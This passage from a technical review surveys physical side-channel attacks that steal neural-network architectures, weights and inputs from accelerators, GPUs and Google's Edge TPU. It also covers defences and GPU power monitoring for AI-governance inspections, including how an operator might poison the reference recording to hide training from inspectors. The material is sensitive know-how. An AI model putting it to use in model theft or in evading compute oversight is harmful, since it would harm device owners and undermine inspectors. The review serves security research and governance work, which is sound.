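The hardest case was the four-bit version with no added parallelism, where a single trace gave the right number of bits 82.7% of the time.

The four averaged traces came from different random inputs unknown to the attacker. Averaging still helped because the hardware settings determine the timing and overall level of activity, which are similar for every input. The input-dependent part of the signal varies from trace to trace and partly cancels out, along with other noise. The same averaging would harm an attack on weights, because the attacker identifies a weight from how the signal changes with known inputs.

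The high accuracy depends on the attacker having only eight versions of the accelerator to choose from. The attacker knew the network and the software that generated the accelerator, and had example traces of all eight versions. There were only eight because every layer used the same settings. If each of the five layers could use any of the eight combinations of settings, there would be 32,768 possible accelerators.

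### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

An attacker can measure at the power supply without sharing a chip with the victim. Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable in an early attack on GPUs, described in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022).

The sensor took only 47,000 samples per second, but this was enough to see individual layers. A GPU usually finishes one operation before it starts the next, and the short pause between them causes a sharp drop in current. A neural network labelled each sample with the type of operation, and other networks estimated the hyperparameters. A final step adjusted these estimates so that each layer's output size matched the next layer's input size.

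On an Nvidia Titan V, 96.8% of the labels were correct. The attack recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. On average, an attacker would need to make corrections equal to 12% of the sequence's length. This is close to ModelSpy's 14% from one metre away, although the networks and GPUs were different. Most of the errors were in short or rare operations.

The attack worked almost as well when the training data came from a second card of the same model. When the training data did not include the victim's card model, between 61% and 94% of the labels were correct, depending on how similar the other cards were to the victim's. Other programs running on the GPU also reduced accuracy, which fell below 50% when they used about half of the GPU's capacity.

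Maia and colleagues found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the input size, not on the numbers in the calculation, so their attack recovered architectures but no weights.

### Checking what a GPU is being used for

Recent studies use the supply current for inspection instead of theft. If countries or companies agreed to limit the training of AI models, inspectors would need to check that a GPU was doing only the work its operator had declared. To do this, they could clamp a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that senses changes in current, around the GPU's power cable.

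In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded side-channel signals from an Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Each recording lasted five seconds, at 10 million samples per second. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Training stood out because the step that updates the weights spends much of its time waiting for memory and draws less power than the calculations around it.

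Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 per second, accuracy hardly changed.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the current during the declared work, and software raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles that recording. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, including training that the operator had tried to disguise in five ways. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

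One false alarm occurred during 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of the false alarm rate on a busy GPU.

The signal was fairly stable over time. Kimpson recorded the GPU generating text in five runs over five days, and the method wrongly flagged only 5 of 850 windows, each the first of its run. But three of the runs were part of the reference, and the other two were recorded on the same day.

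A reference from only one day was much less reliable. When Kimpson used about four minutes of one run as the reference, the method flagged 29% of the windows from other days, compared with 11% of the remaining windows from the same run. The short reference and a different rule for flagging windows may explain part of these high rates, but not the gap between them. Kimpson recommends recording the reference over several sessions. An attacker who uses templates may have the same problem, because the victim's traces come from a different day than the profiling traces.

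The method can also fail if the operator secretly runs training while the inspector records the reference, because the software can then learn to accept training and raise no alarm later. The experiment used one small model on one GPU, while a data centre may run many models on thousands of GPUs.

### Why layers and workloads are easier to see than weights

A workload can run for hours and a layer for milliseconds, and both change activity across a large part of the chip. Changing a weight affects a few bit flips, each lasting about a nanosecond.

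Little of that fast detail reaches the power cable, because voltage regulators and capacitors smooth the current. In short recordings Kimpson made at 100 million samples per second, 99.3% of the variation during training was below 20 kHz. One cycle at that frequency lasts 50 microseconds, during which a 1.7 GHz GPU completes 85,000 clock cycles.

A single weight has a very small effect on that scale. For example, a GPU that draws 500 watts uses 25 millijoules in 50 microseconds. Suppose that changing one weight adds five bit flips each time the GPU uses it, and that each flip takes 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules). A single use then changes the total energy by two parts in a trillion. Even a million uses would change it by only two parts in a million, about an eighth of the smallest step of a 16-bit digitiser whose range covers the full 500 watts.

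The real effect would be smaller still, because a different weight causes more bit flips for some inputs and fewer for others. A slow sensor adds up the effects of many inputs, so these differences largely cancel.

Measuring closer to the chip avoids much of this loss. *BarraCUDA* recovered weights from measurements at capacitors in the GPU's power-supply circuit, where fast signals were still present. On the small FPGA arrays, a power measurement was enough because only a few multipliers were active at once.

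## How well can the input be recovered from a single run?

One run can be enough to recover a recognisable image, but the clearest results come from simple images or hardware that does little else at the same time. On more complex accelerators, attackers have had more success in identifying the type of image than in reconstructing the image itself. An attacker can record the effect of a weight millions of times because it stays the same from run to run, but may get only one trace of a particular input, such as a picture from a security camera, because the camera never takes exactly the same picture twice.

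### One input, many multiplications

A network uses each input value many times within a run, which partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. In the first layer of VGG-16, for example, 64 kernels of 3×3 weights slide across the image. Each kernel covers most pixels at nine positions, so the chip multiplies each of those pixels by 576 weights.

If the attacker knows the weights, recovering the input works much like recovering weights. Méndez Real and Salvador explain that the attacker cuts the single trace into one piece for each multiplication by a known weight and uses the pieces as separate traces in a correlation analysis. Batina and colleagues used this method on a microcontroller to recover each input from a single measurement.

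Each pixel is used in 576 multiplications. By the standard estimate, 576 measurements are enough to recover it if the correlation is at least 0.22, which means an SNR of about 0.05 with a perfect leakage model. But only 64 of the products come at the start of a sum. The rest are added to a total that already includes neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to recover those pixels first. With only 64 measurements, the SNR would have to be about 0.5. The FP16 attack on the Jetson Nano needed up to 20 million traces to recover a weight, about 35,000 times as many as the 576 measurements available for a pixel. An accelerator also does many of these multiplications at once, so the attacker cannot measure them separately.

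Language models reuse some values far more often. To choose the next token, Llama 3.2 1B multiplies a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, by a public table with a row for each of its 128,256 possible tokens. Each number in the list therefore takes part in 128,256 multiplications. In their attack on a Raspberry Pi 5, Alhalawani and colleagues recorded about 11 million samples during this step, or one for every 23 multiplications. They could not examine the multiplications one by one, so they trained a neural network to estimate the whole hidden state from a trace.

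From the estimate, the researchers identified 94.3% of generated words when the training data included those words. For other words, the median rank of the correct token was 54 out of 128,256. They could also recover the prompt's general meaning because the hidden state depends on the prompt. Their main dataset was very regular, because every prompt asked the model to say "hello" and one of 50 keywords.

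### Exact values, an outline or a class

The requirement to know the weights is hard to meet. Horváth and colleagues point out that errors in extracted weights carry over to the recovered input. Extracting the weights also requires known inputs, so an attacker would have to do it on their own copy of the device or hope that the victim uses a public model.

Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, argue that exact recovery is often unnecessary. A cryptographic key is useless unless every bit is right, but a patient loses privacy as soon as someone learns the diagnosis. Less ambitious attacks need less knowledge:

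| What the attacker recovers | What the attacker needs | What a medical scan might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pixel values | Architecture and weights, or a profiling stage with known images | The scan itself |
| Outline | Architecture, to match parts of the trace to parts of the image | Which organ it shows |
| Class | Labelled traces from an identical device running the same network | Whether it shows a disease |

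### The first image recovered from an accelerator

In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) published the first power attack on the inputs of a neural network accelerator. They attacked an FPGA that classified images from MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits in white on black. They used a board designed for power measurements, with a resistor and an amplifier on the supply line. Without the amplifier, the signal was about the same size as the noise.

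The accelerator processed one kernel position per clock cycle, so each cycle's power depended on only a few neighbouring pixels. However, the power supply network spread each cycle's signal into the next. To correct for this, Wei and colleagues fitted a capacitor's charging and discharging curve to each cycle and subtracted the curve's tail from the cycles that followed.

The simpler attack recovers an outline of the input digit. When the kernel slides across a uniform background, the pixels under it stay the same, so few bits flip and the chip draws little power. The attacker treats every cycle below a power threshold as background and the rest as part of the digit. The attack needs the power trace of only one kernel and no knowledge of the weights.

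To test whether the outlines were recognisable, the team gave them to a separate classifier that was right on 99.2% of the original images. It recognised 81.6% of the outlines when the accelerator used 3×3 kernels and 64.6% when it used 5×5 kernels. A larger kernel overlaps the digit from further away, so the strokes look thicker and a 1, for example, can look like an 8.

With 5×5 kernels, however, only 74.6% of pixels were correct, whereas a completely black image would score about 81% on MNIST. The outlines were still recognisable because most errors thickened the strokes without destroying the digit's shape.

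The second attack estimates pixel values, but the attacker must first run known images through the accelerator. With a 3×3 kernel, the power used in one cycle depends on 12 pixels, because the kernel moves from one group of nine to an overlapping group. Those pixels have 2⁹⁶ possible combinations of values, far too many to test. Wei and colleagues measured the power used to process the same 12 pixels with nine different kernels, then looked for similar sets of measurements among those from 300 known images.

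This search returned many candidates for each group of pixels. Neighbouring groups overlap, so the software chose candidates that agreed on the pixels they shared. The classifier then recognised 89.8% of 200 recovered digits. When the software instead averaged all the candidates, the average pixel error rose only from 1.65 to 2.98 on a scale of 0 to 255, but recognition fell to 15% because the digits lost their edges.

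The choice of images helped both attacks. The outline attack needs a large, plain background, which a typical photograph does not have. In the second attack, the known images and the victim's images were digits from the same collection. Wei and colleagues also tried a mammogram, using the measurements from the digits. The recovered image showed the shape of the breast and some of the change in brightness towards its centre, but not every detail.

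The hardware was also simple. All the network's weights were 1 or −1, and the attack relied on a circuit that feeds pixels through the kernel in a fixed order. Wei and colleagues state that the attack does not apply directly to GPUs or TPUs.

Méndez Real, in *Security of Embedded AI*, describes an attack that records emissions from the bus carrying the image to the accelerator instead of emissions from the arithmetic. The attacker therefore does not need to know the network. This attack also used MNIST, and its success depended heavily on the dataset and on controlled conditions.

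### From digits to photographs

In a 2024 experiment, Horváth and colleagues identified 88.6% of MNIST digits from electromagnetic traces without using any information about the network's architecture or weights. But they did use about 9,000 labelled traces of the same network running on the same board to train a type of classifier originally designed to recognise people by their voices. The traces of different digits looked the same to the eye.

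The classifier may have relied partly on how much of each image was black. It did best on 0s and 1s, the digits with the most and the least ink on average. Liu and colleagues later found that an all-black image gave a visibly different trace on the same model of board, which suggests that the accelerator skips multiplications by zero. Photographs rarely contain large areas of pure black, so an attack that works on digits may not work on them.

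Liu and colleagues tested this with an attack called ScaAR. They held a probe at a capacitor on the back of the FPGA board, where the chip's package was not in the way, and recorded one trace per image without averaging. They also attacked a Raspberry Pi 3, whose processor they slowed to 600 MHz to suit their oscilloscope. Each test had ten classes:

| Victim network | Device | Images | Attacker's accuracy | Network's own accuracy |
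|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 layers | FPGA | MNIST digits | 45.6% | 84.2% |
| LeNet-5 | FPGA | MNIST digits | 74.5% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-18 | FPGA | MNIST digits | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | FPGA | CIFAR-10 photographs | 54.7% | 54.3% |
| ResNet-18 | FPGA | CIFAR-10 photographs | 89.4% | 94.1% |
| SqueezeNet | FPGA | ImageNet photographs | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Raspberry Pi 3 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.3% | 72.4% |

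Photographs were not consistently harder than digits. The choice of network made a larger difference, although the table does not show why.

The result in the last row is surprisingly high. The attacker was right 96.3% of the time using only noisy emissions and about 9,000 training examples. LeNet-5 processed the photographs themselves but classified only 72.4% of them correctly. A trace can contain information about an image that the network fails to use, but a gap this large should be checked further. If the researchers recorded all the images of one class together, for example, slow changes in temperature could have helped the attacker's classifier tell the classes apart. Recording the images in random order would rule this out.

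Later results on the same model of board were much lower. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Session*, again used CIFAR-10 photographs, but built the accelerator with FINN, an open-source tool that gives every layer its own hardware. The victim network classified 89% of the photographs correctly. After aligning the traces, the attacker identified the class of 43.8% of the photographs, still more than four times the 10% expected from guessing.

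The amount of parallel hardware also affected the attacker's accuracy, which was 50.2% for the fastest version of the accelerator and 26.6% for the slowest, which split each layer's work over more clock cycles. Parallel computation makes individual weights harder to recover, but the most parallel version revealed the most about the class. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the researchers had to move the probe for the slowest version, which leaked at a different capacitor.

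The attack failed when the training traces came from an accelerator that used different types of FPGA circuits for memory or arithmetic, even though the network and its weights were the same. Accuracy was usually close to 10% and at best about 15%. An attacker who does not know the design therefore needs a device with exactly the same design to collect training traces from.

### Rebuilding images on the Edge TPU

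In April 2026, Pankner and colleagues presented an attack that reconstructs images processed by Google's Edge TPU, a commercial chip whose design, unlike an FPGA's, neither the attacker nor the user can change. They built a dedicated setup to record the chip's electromagnetic emissions at high resolution, and recovered images from several network architectures running on it.

Pankner and colleagues combined profiling with a generative neural network that learns to turn each trace from the profiling device into the matching image. To train it, they designed their own loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the original image. The attacker can then give the trained network a trace from the victim's device.

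This approach avoids isolating single multiplications, which would be very difficult on the Edge TPU. If the chip has a 64×64 grid of multipliers, as Kurian and colleagues inferred, up to 4,096 multiplications take place in each clock cycle. A generative network can use any pattern in the trace related to the image, even if the attacker does not know what causes it.

However, a generative network can also add details that were never in the trace. If a trace reveals only that the image shows a 3, a network trained on digits could draw a typical 3. A classifier would count the result as correct, although it contains nothing of the victim's handwriting. In a medical scan, an invented detail could look like a tumour. A similarity score is therefore more informative if researchers also compare the original with a typical image of the same class. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators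 in Shared FPGAs*, which used an on-chip sensor, makes a similar distinction between recovered detail and colours that the software added.

Generative attacks have also had trouble with varied images. Liu and colleagues found an earlier attack, which needed averaged traces, hard to reproduce on datasets more complicated than MNIST because its generative network tended to produce the same few images whatever the trace. More recently, Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, used generative networks to reconstruct images and audio from on-chip sensor readings, and reports that the attacks worked across different FPGAs and operating conditions.

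### A scan recovered from a real compute-in-memory chip

The way compute-in-memory chips process an image can make its brightness easier to recover. In *Late Breaking Results*, Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026) published the first power attack based on measurements of a fabricated analogue compute-in-memory circuit.

The circuit, made in a 28-nanometre process, multiplies up to 256 inputs by 32 sets of weights at once. It represents its results as voltages on capacitors rather than currents through resistive cells. The team ran the convolutional layers of VGG-16 on it and tried to recover a greyscale MRI scan from the power use of the first layer. They put a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines, amplified the signal and recorded 25 billion samples per second. The circuit ran at 200 MHz, so they recorded about 125 samples per clock cycle.

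The attack relies on the circuit reading each input one bit at a time. For every 3×3 patch of the scan, the circuit processes the lowest bit of all nine pixels, then the next bit, and so on for eight cycles. An input bit of 0 always gives a product of zero, so the circuit draws more current when more of the nine bits are 1. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues used the highest peak in each cycle to estimate the share of 1s.

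If pⱼ is the share of 1s among the nine pixels for bit j, the patch's average brightness is

b = p₀ + 2p₁ + 4p₂ + … + 128p₇

Suppose one of the nine pixels has a brightness of 3 (binary 11), another has a brightness of 1 (binary 01) and the rest are black. Two pixels have a 1 in the lowest bit and one has a 1 in the next, so b = 2/9 + 2 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is the average brightness of the nine pixels. The bits arrive in separate cycles, so the attacker can weight each one by its place value instead of relying on the total number of 1s, which is a poor measure of a pixel's brightness.

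The attacker needs to know the circuit's size and the order in which it processes the bits, but not the weights. Each input bit affects 160 columns of the circuit at the same time, so differences between individual weights partly average out.

The recovered image is slightly blurred because each value is an average over nine pixels. Even with perfect knowledge of the shares, the reconstruction would have had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the original. The measured traces gave 0.71 for one supply line and 0.68 for the other, and the main structures of the scan were visible in both images. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues tested only this one scan, do not give the score of a blank or average image for comparison, and do not say whether they averaged several runs.

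The measurement answers one objection to the earlier simulations, which left out some or all of the noise of real hardware:

| | Wang and colleagues | Mir and colleagues | Wilhelmstätter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of traces | Circuit simulation | Gate-level simulation | Measurement of a 28-nanometre circuit |
| Noise | None, or up to 3 milliwatts of white noise | None | Noise from the circuit, supply and instruments |
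| Hardware in each trace | One of 23 memory blocks | One adder tree | One array of 256 rows and 32 sets of weights |
| Secret recovered | Architecture | Four-bit weights | One image |

It does not confirm that the simulated attacks on architectures and weights would work on real chips, because those secrets leak in different ways. All three attacks also used a trace from a single block of hardware, while a complete accelerator may have many blocks on the same supply line.

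The effect of those additional blocks would depend on how the chip divides its work. If they applied different kernels to the same patch, they would all receive the same input bits, and their currents would add to the signal. If they processed different patches or layers, their currents would hide the signal, and an attacker with only one run could not average them out.

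## What do laboratory attackers know and control that a real attacker may not?

The owner of a camera or drone could meet most of the conditions that laboratory attacks assume, because nobody limits how long they keep the device or what they do to it. A data-centre technician could meet some of them, and a passer-by very few. But even an owner would need about 60 years on a single graphics card to recover all 5.3 million parameters of one small image classifier at the speed of *BarraCUDA*.

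According to a 2024 review by Horváth and colleagues, all the published attacks assume that the attacker can get close to an unprotected device, record its power use or emissions, and study an identical device first. Attacks on parameters also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture and inputs. The review gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal its neural network. That person can reach the machine, but may not be able to load other networks onto it or leave a probe in place for ten days.

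Three other attackers would fare roughly as follows:

| Assumption | Owner of an edge device | Data-centre insider | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical device to study | Yes, by buying a second one | Yes, if the same GPU is for sale or rent | Only after finding out which model the victim uses |
| Known architecture | Obtainable from the chip's emissions | Obtainable from the power cable or an antenna | Mostly, within a few metres |
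| Known inputs | Yes, if the digital data are readable | Yes, for requests the insider sends | No |
| Chosen inputs | Yes, if the device accepts files | Partly, since the GPU may process other customers' requests in the same batch | No |
| Clean trigger | Only a pattern in the signal | Only a pattern in the signal | Only a pattern in the signal |
| No countermeasures | Up to the manufacturer | Up to the manufacturer and operator | Up to the manufacturer and operator |
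| Millions of repeats | Yes | Only while nobody notices | No |

### Exact inputs

In correlation analysis, the attacker predicts which bits flip, and so needs the exact numbers that enter the network. Holding a picture in front of a camera does not reveal these numbers, because the lens, sensor and image processing change the pixel values. The owner could try to read the digital image on its way to the accelerator, but Horváth and colleagues point out that a device may encrypt its inputs in transit and decrypt them only when the network runs.

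A small error in the assumed input can make the attacker's prediction wrong. In the earlier example, a weight of 3 and an input of 5 change a register from 20 to 35, which flips five bits. If the attacker believes the input was 6, they predict a total of 38 and only three flips.

Input errors do more harm to later partial sums, which depend on more inputs. Suppose the attacker has each input exactly right in 90% of runs, and that a single wrong input makes a prediction useless. The ninth partial sum of a 3×3 kernel depends on nine inputs, which are all right in 39% of runs. The correlation falls to 39% of its normal value, and the attack needs 6.7 times as many traces. If each input were right only half the time, the attack would need about 260,000 times as many. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because a prediction based on a slightly wrong input often still gets the higher bits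 right.

An attacker who can choose the inputs can do more than one who only knows them. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues needed chosen inputs only to isolate single INT8 weights. The owner of a device that accepts image files could isolate first-layer weights this way. For deeper layers, the team suggests solving systems of linear equations to find images that produce zeros in the right places in those layers, but has not shown that this works.

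Attacks that recover inputs usually assume that the victim's data resemble the attacker's training data. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* states this assumption explicitly. Its classifiers learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the attack presumes that the victim's pictures fall into the same categories. If the victim's picture were an X-ray, such a classifier would still assign it one of those 1,000 labels.

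### A starting signal and enough time

A trigger from the board is the easiest of these conditions to do without. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues set the oscilloscope to start recording when the measured signal rose at the beginning of the first layer, so the board did not have to provide a trigger. An attacker who uses this method gets less regular recordings and spends more time aligning them, but can still recover weights from a GPU.

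The number of repeats is a harder limit. A camera that processes 30 frames a second would take 7.7 days to produce the 20 million traces that some FP16 weights needed. A device that ran its network once a second would take 231 days. If the manufacturer updated the network during that time, the attacker's traces would come from two sets of weights. An update after a successful extraction would help the manufacturer less, because the attacker could keep using the stolen copy or train it further.

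A real attacker cannot choose whether a target has countermeasures. The Jetson boards and the Edge TPU had none, which was realistic because the researchers attacked commercial products running standard software. A different design could make the same attack much harder. For example, if a chip carried out the nine multiplications of a kernel in random order, a given weight would leak at a given moment in only one run in nine, and an attack on that moment would need at least 81 times as many traces.

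### Templates and the chip they came from

In *BarraCUDA*, the attacker uses a second device to find where and when the weights leak, then recovers them using only the victim's traces. Horvath and colleagues think an attacker without a second board could search for the leaks blindly, but this would take much more computing. Template attacks depend more heavily on the second device because they compare the victim's traces directly with measurements from it. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), a paper on protecting neural networks, a template attacker who has done this preparation ideally needs only a few runs of the victim's device.

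To build templates, the attacker records traces with known values, sorts them into classes (for example, by the number of 1s in a product) and calculates the average signal μ of each class and the spread σ of the noise. Each candidate weight w then predicts a class for every victim trace, because the attacker knows the input x. With a single measurement t from each trace and the same noise in every class, the candidate's score is

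score(w) = −Σ (t − μ(w, x))² / (2σ²)

The candidate with the highest score has predicted averages that lie closest to the measurements.

In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo and colleagues used this method to recover a 32-bit floating-point weight from a microcontroller. For each of 500 sets of random network weights between −2 and 2, they recorded 100 traces with different inputs. They kept five samples from each trace, taken where the signal most closely followed the number of 1s in the product. Only 16 of the 33 possible classes had enough traces to average directly, so they estimated the averages for the other 17 by extending a straight line through the measured ones.

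At the first of the five samples, the noise was two to three times larger than the difference between neighbouring classes. A single trace therefore revealed little, but the evidence added up quickly:

| Traces from the attacked network | Attempts that returned the exact weight |
|---|---|
| 38 | 64% |
| 73 | 88% |
| 138 | 95% |
| 171 | 99% |
| 263 | 100% |

The attack targets the product of one weight and one input, before the chip adds it to a running total, so the attacker does not need to know the network's other weights. An error in one first-layer weight should not affect the search for the next. In deeper layers, the inputs would still depend on the weights of earlier layers.

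Fillo and colleagues recorded the profiling traces and the attack traces on the same physical board, which they reprogrammed in between. They leave transfer to other boards, and even to other measurement sessions, for future work. They do not report how many traces plain correlation analysis would have needed. At the five samples, the signal's correlation with the number of 1s ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. For a correlation of 0.74, the standard estimate is only 34 traces. Candidate values such as half the true weight would raise that number, but it is unclear how much the profiling helped.

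### Carrying a template to another chip

Two chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform, and measurement setups differ too. Suppose the templates give an average signal of 50 for a product with ten 1s, and one unit more for each additional 1. If the signal from the victim's chip is three units higher throughout, a product with ten 1s looks like one with thirteen.

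Correlation analysis does not have this problem, since adding a constant to every measurement leaves the correlation unchanged. Template attackers can correct for a constant difference by subtracting each device's average from its measurements and dividing by their spread. According to Bursztein and colleagues, this made template attacks between 16-bit microcontrollers significantly more effective. The correction does not help if the second chip leaks at a slightly different moment or if the signal has a different shape.

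The best measurements of the loss come from cryptographic devices. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) attacked microcontrollers running the AES cipher. When both the device and the key differed from those used for profiling, the best attack needed more than 20 times as many traces as a similar attack with the same device and key. They also cite a template attack on a wireless keyboard that always succeeded on the keyboard used for profiling but only 28% of the time on another.

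Much of the loss came from how researchers tune their classifiers. Tuning on traces from the same chip used for training favours classifiers that have learned that chip's peculiarities. Bhasin and colleagues used several devices instead, which improved the attacks about tenfold and, by their account, cancelled out the effect of changing devices. An attacker can easily buy several copies of a cheap camera, but several data-centre GPUs would be expensive.

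An attacker also has to be sure that the copies are identical. One of the two laboratories in the study by Bursztein and colleagues at first unknowingly used a different version of the microcontroller, and the two versions differed measurably. Even with the right version, one laboratory had to set its oscilloscope to twice the voltage range of the other. Transferring a profile between devices is not always difficult. Bursztein and colleagues review one earlier study that did so successfully between certified chips for RSA encryption, but another had to adapt its classifier from one iPhone to the next just to recognise which app was running.

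With a 20-fold loss, the attack in *Guess My Weight* would need about 3,400 traces instead of 171, still a small number for a microcontroller. For an attack that already needs millions of traces, the same loss could turn days of recording into months. Attacks that recover a network's architecture seem to transfer more easily, at least between chips of the same model. Maia and colleagues' power-cable attack worked almost as well on a second graphics card of the same model, but it relied on the length and shape of whole layers.

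### TPUXtract: an architecture recovered layer by layer

On a GPU, an attacker who knows the network's architecture may still not know enough to start recovering weights. TensorRT, the Nvidia software that *BarraCUDA* attacked, times several programs for each layer and keeps the fastest, so the attacker's copy of a network could sum its products in a different order from the victim's copy.

Most attacks that recover a network's architecture recognise only settings that appeared in their training data. With TPUXtract, Kurian and colleagues recovered unfamiliar networks from Google's Edge TPU without training a classifier. They used a Coral Dev Board, a small computer that contains the chip. They removed its fan and heat sink, cooled it with an external fan and placed a probe over the spot with the strongest signal. A pin on the board signalled the start of each run, and an instrument then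 detected a known pattern in the signal to align the recording more precisely.

A layer's trace depends on the layers before it. For example, a pooling layer has four times as much data to process after a convolution with 32 kernels as after one with eight, so its trace looks different. Kurian and colleagues considered 5,528 possible settings for each layer:

| Layer type | Possible settings |
|---|---|
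| Convolution | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (treats each channel separately) | 48 |
| Pooling | 48 |
| Fully connected | 5,000 |

Preparing templates for every combination of two layers would take about 30 million recordings, and each further layer would multiply that number by 5,528.

The team avoided this by building the templates during the attack. After recording the victim network, they ran a one-layer network on the TPU for each of the 5,528 settings and recorded one trace of each. They slid each template along the victim's trace and calculated the correlation at each position. The best match gave the layer's settings and starting point. They then ran 5,528 two-layer networks, each starting with the layer they had just found, and continued adding layers this way until the remaining trace was too short to contain another. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers.

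Each layer took about three hours, including two and three quarter hours to record the templates. At that rate, a 28-layer version of MobileNet would take three and a half days, and the largest network in the tests, with 242 layers, would take a month.

The attack recovered an average of 99.91% of hyperparameters correctly across 18 networks. This figure does not cover weights. In 14 of the networks, every hyperparameter was correct. In MobileNet V2, one of 308 was wrong, because the attack found 963 neurons in a fully connected layer that had 965. An attacker who can see the network's output could correct this kind of error by counting the scores in it.

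In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The figure is less impressive because Kurian and colleagues assumed in the accuracy tests that the attacker had guessed all these connections correctly. Their method of finding the connections also involves editing the victim's weights, which a thief normally cannot do. To find out which layers feed an addition, they set the weights of earlier layers to zero and watched whether the signal weakened. This revealed nothing for layers that join two outputs end to end. They mention controlled inputs or deliberately induced faults as substitutes for editing the weights, but did not try them.

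The published list also leaves out some common settings, including 1×1 kernels and kernel counts that are not powers of two. The standard MobileNet V2 uses many 1×1 kernels and has layers with 24 or 96 kernels. Kurian and colleagues say that an attacker can extend the list, but each added setting takes more time. They do not explain how the networks they tested fit the published list.

Like *Guess My Weight*, the paper describes an attacker who swaps known and unknown networks on the same setup. It reports no test with templates from a second Edge TPU. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release from the researchers' university, NC State, instead describes an attacker who has another device with the same specifications. An attacker who owns the target device and can load new networks onto it does not need a second one. On a locked product, the attacker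 would need a second device, and the result would depend on how well the templates transfer between the two. They might transfer well, because a layer's template covers thousands of samples and does not rely on small differences in signal strength.

### The cost of a whole model

The estimate of 60 years combines *BarraCUDA*'s six minutes per FP16 weight with the size of its target network, EfficientNet-B0, in its standard form:

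5,300,000 × 6 minutes = 31.8 million minutes ≈ 60 years

A thousand cards could do the work in 22 days if they split it perfectly. That split would be difficult because the weights of a kernel must be recovered in order, and a kernel with 1,000 weights would occupy one card for about four days. If renting a card cost 20 cents an hour, the total would be about $106,000. Training such a small network from scratch probably costs less, so the theft would make sense only if the training data were hard to obtain. A model with a billion weights would take a thousand cards more than 11 years.

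Horvath and colleagues say that extracting the full network was beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. Better software might also reduce the six minutes needed per weight. An INT8 weight took almost as long, despite having far fewer candidates and needing fewer traces, which suggests that much of the time goes into work that does not depend on the number of candidates, such as reading the traces.

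The estimate also assumes that deeper layers are as easy to attack as the first two. Horvath and colleagues expect the number of traces to stay the same because their method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. But in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, weights in deeper layers were harder to recover.

For INT8 networks, each search in a deeper layer covers 2³² candidates, which is a much larger obstacle. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, searching for one group of four weights would take about 500 days on one card. EfficientNet-B0 would contain about 1.3 million such groups, so searching for them all would take 1.8 million years. An attacker would therefore need a way to isolate single weights in deeper layers too.

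### When most of the weights are already public

The attack takes much less time if a company has retrained only part of a public model. Replacing the last layer of EfficientNet-B0 to distinguish ten products would give that layer 12,800 new weights. At six minutes each, recovering them would take 53 days on one card, or about five days on ten cards that each handled the weights for one product. The attacker could also calculate the inputs to the last layer exactly, because all the earlier weights are public, so errors would not build up from layer to layer.

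Retraining the whole network would make every weight secret again, but most would probably stay close to their public values. That could help an attacker, because searching only near each public value would exclude the simple fractions of the true weight that were hardest to rule out in *Guess My Weight*.

An attacker can take a similar shortcut with language models. Companies often adapt them with low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large public matrix unchanged and adds the product of two narrow ones. If the public matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow ones are eight numbers wide, the attacker has to recover 65,536 new weights instead of 16.8 million. The attacker loses this shortcut if the company adds the product to the public matrix before releasing the model, because the chip then never handles the narrow matrices separately. *BarraCUDA* did not test any of these cases, since its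 target network had random weights.

### How Nvidia and Google responded

After *BarraCUDA*, Nvidia advised preventing physical access. The operator of a locked server room can follow this advice, but a company that sells cameras cannot, because its customers have physical access to every device they buy.

Kurian and colleagues disclosed their attack to Google and thank six of its employees for feedback. A Google research programme paid for part of the work. According to Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, the researchers worked directly with Google to help it learn how vulnerable its chips were. Neither the paper nor the university's press release mentions a fix. Kurian told Gizmodo that the method might also work on smartphones, although their compact construction would make the signals harder to record.

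## How much protection do shielding, masking and added noise give?

A defence can stop one attack but barely hinder another that uses the same measurements. In an experiment on a microcontroller, a standard attack recovered 12% of a defended network's important weights, while an attack adapted to the defence recovered 96% from the same traces. A claim that a protected chip does not leak therefore depends on how its designers tested for leaks.

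| Defence | Effect on the measurement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding and filtering | Weakens the signal outside the case or on the power cable | Space and money |
| Added noise | Lowers the SNR | Power |
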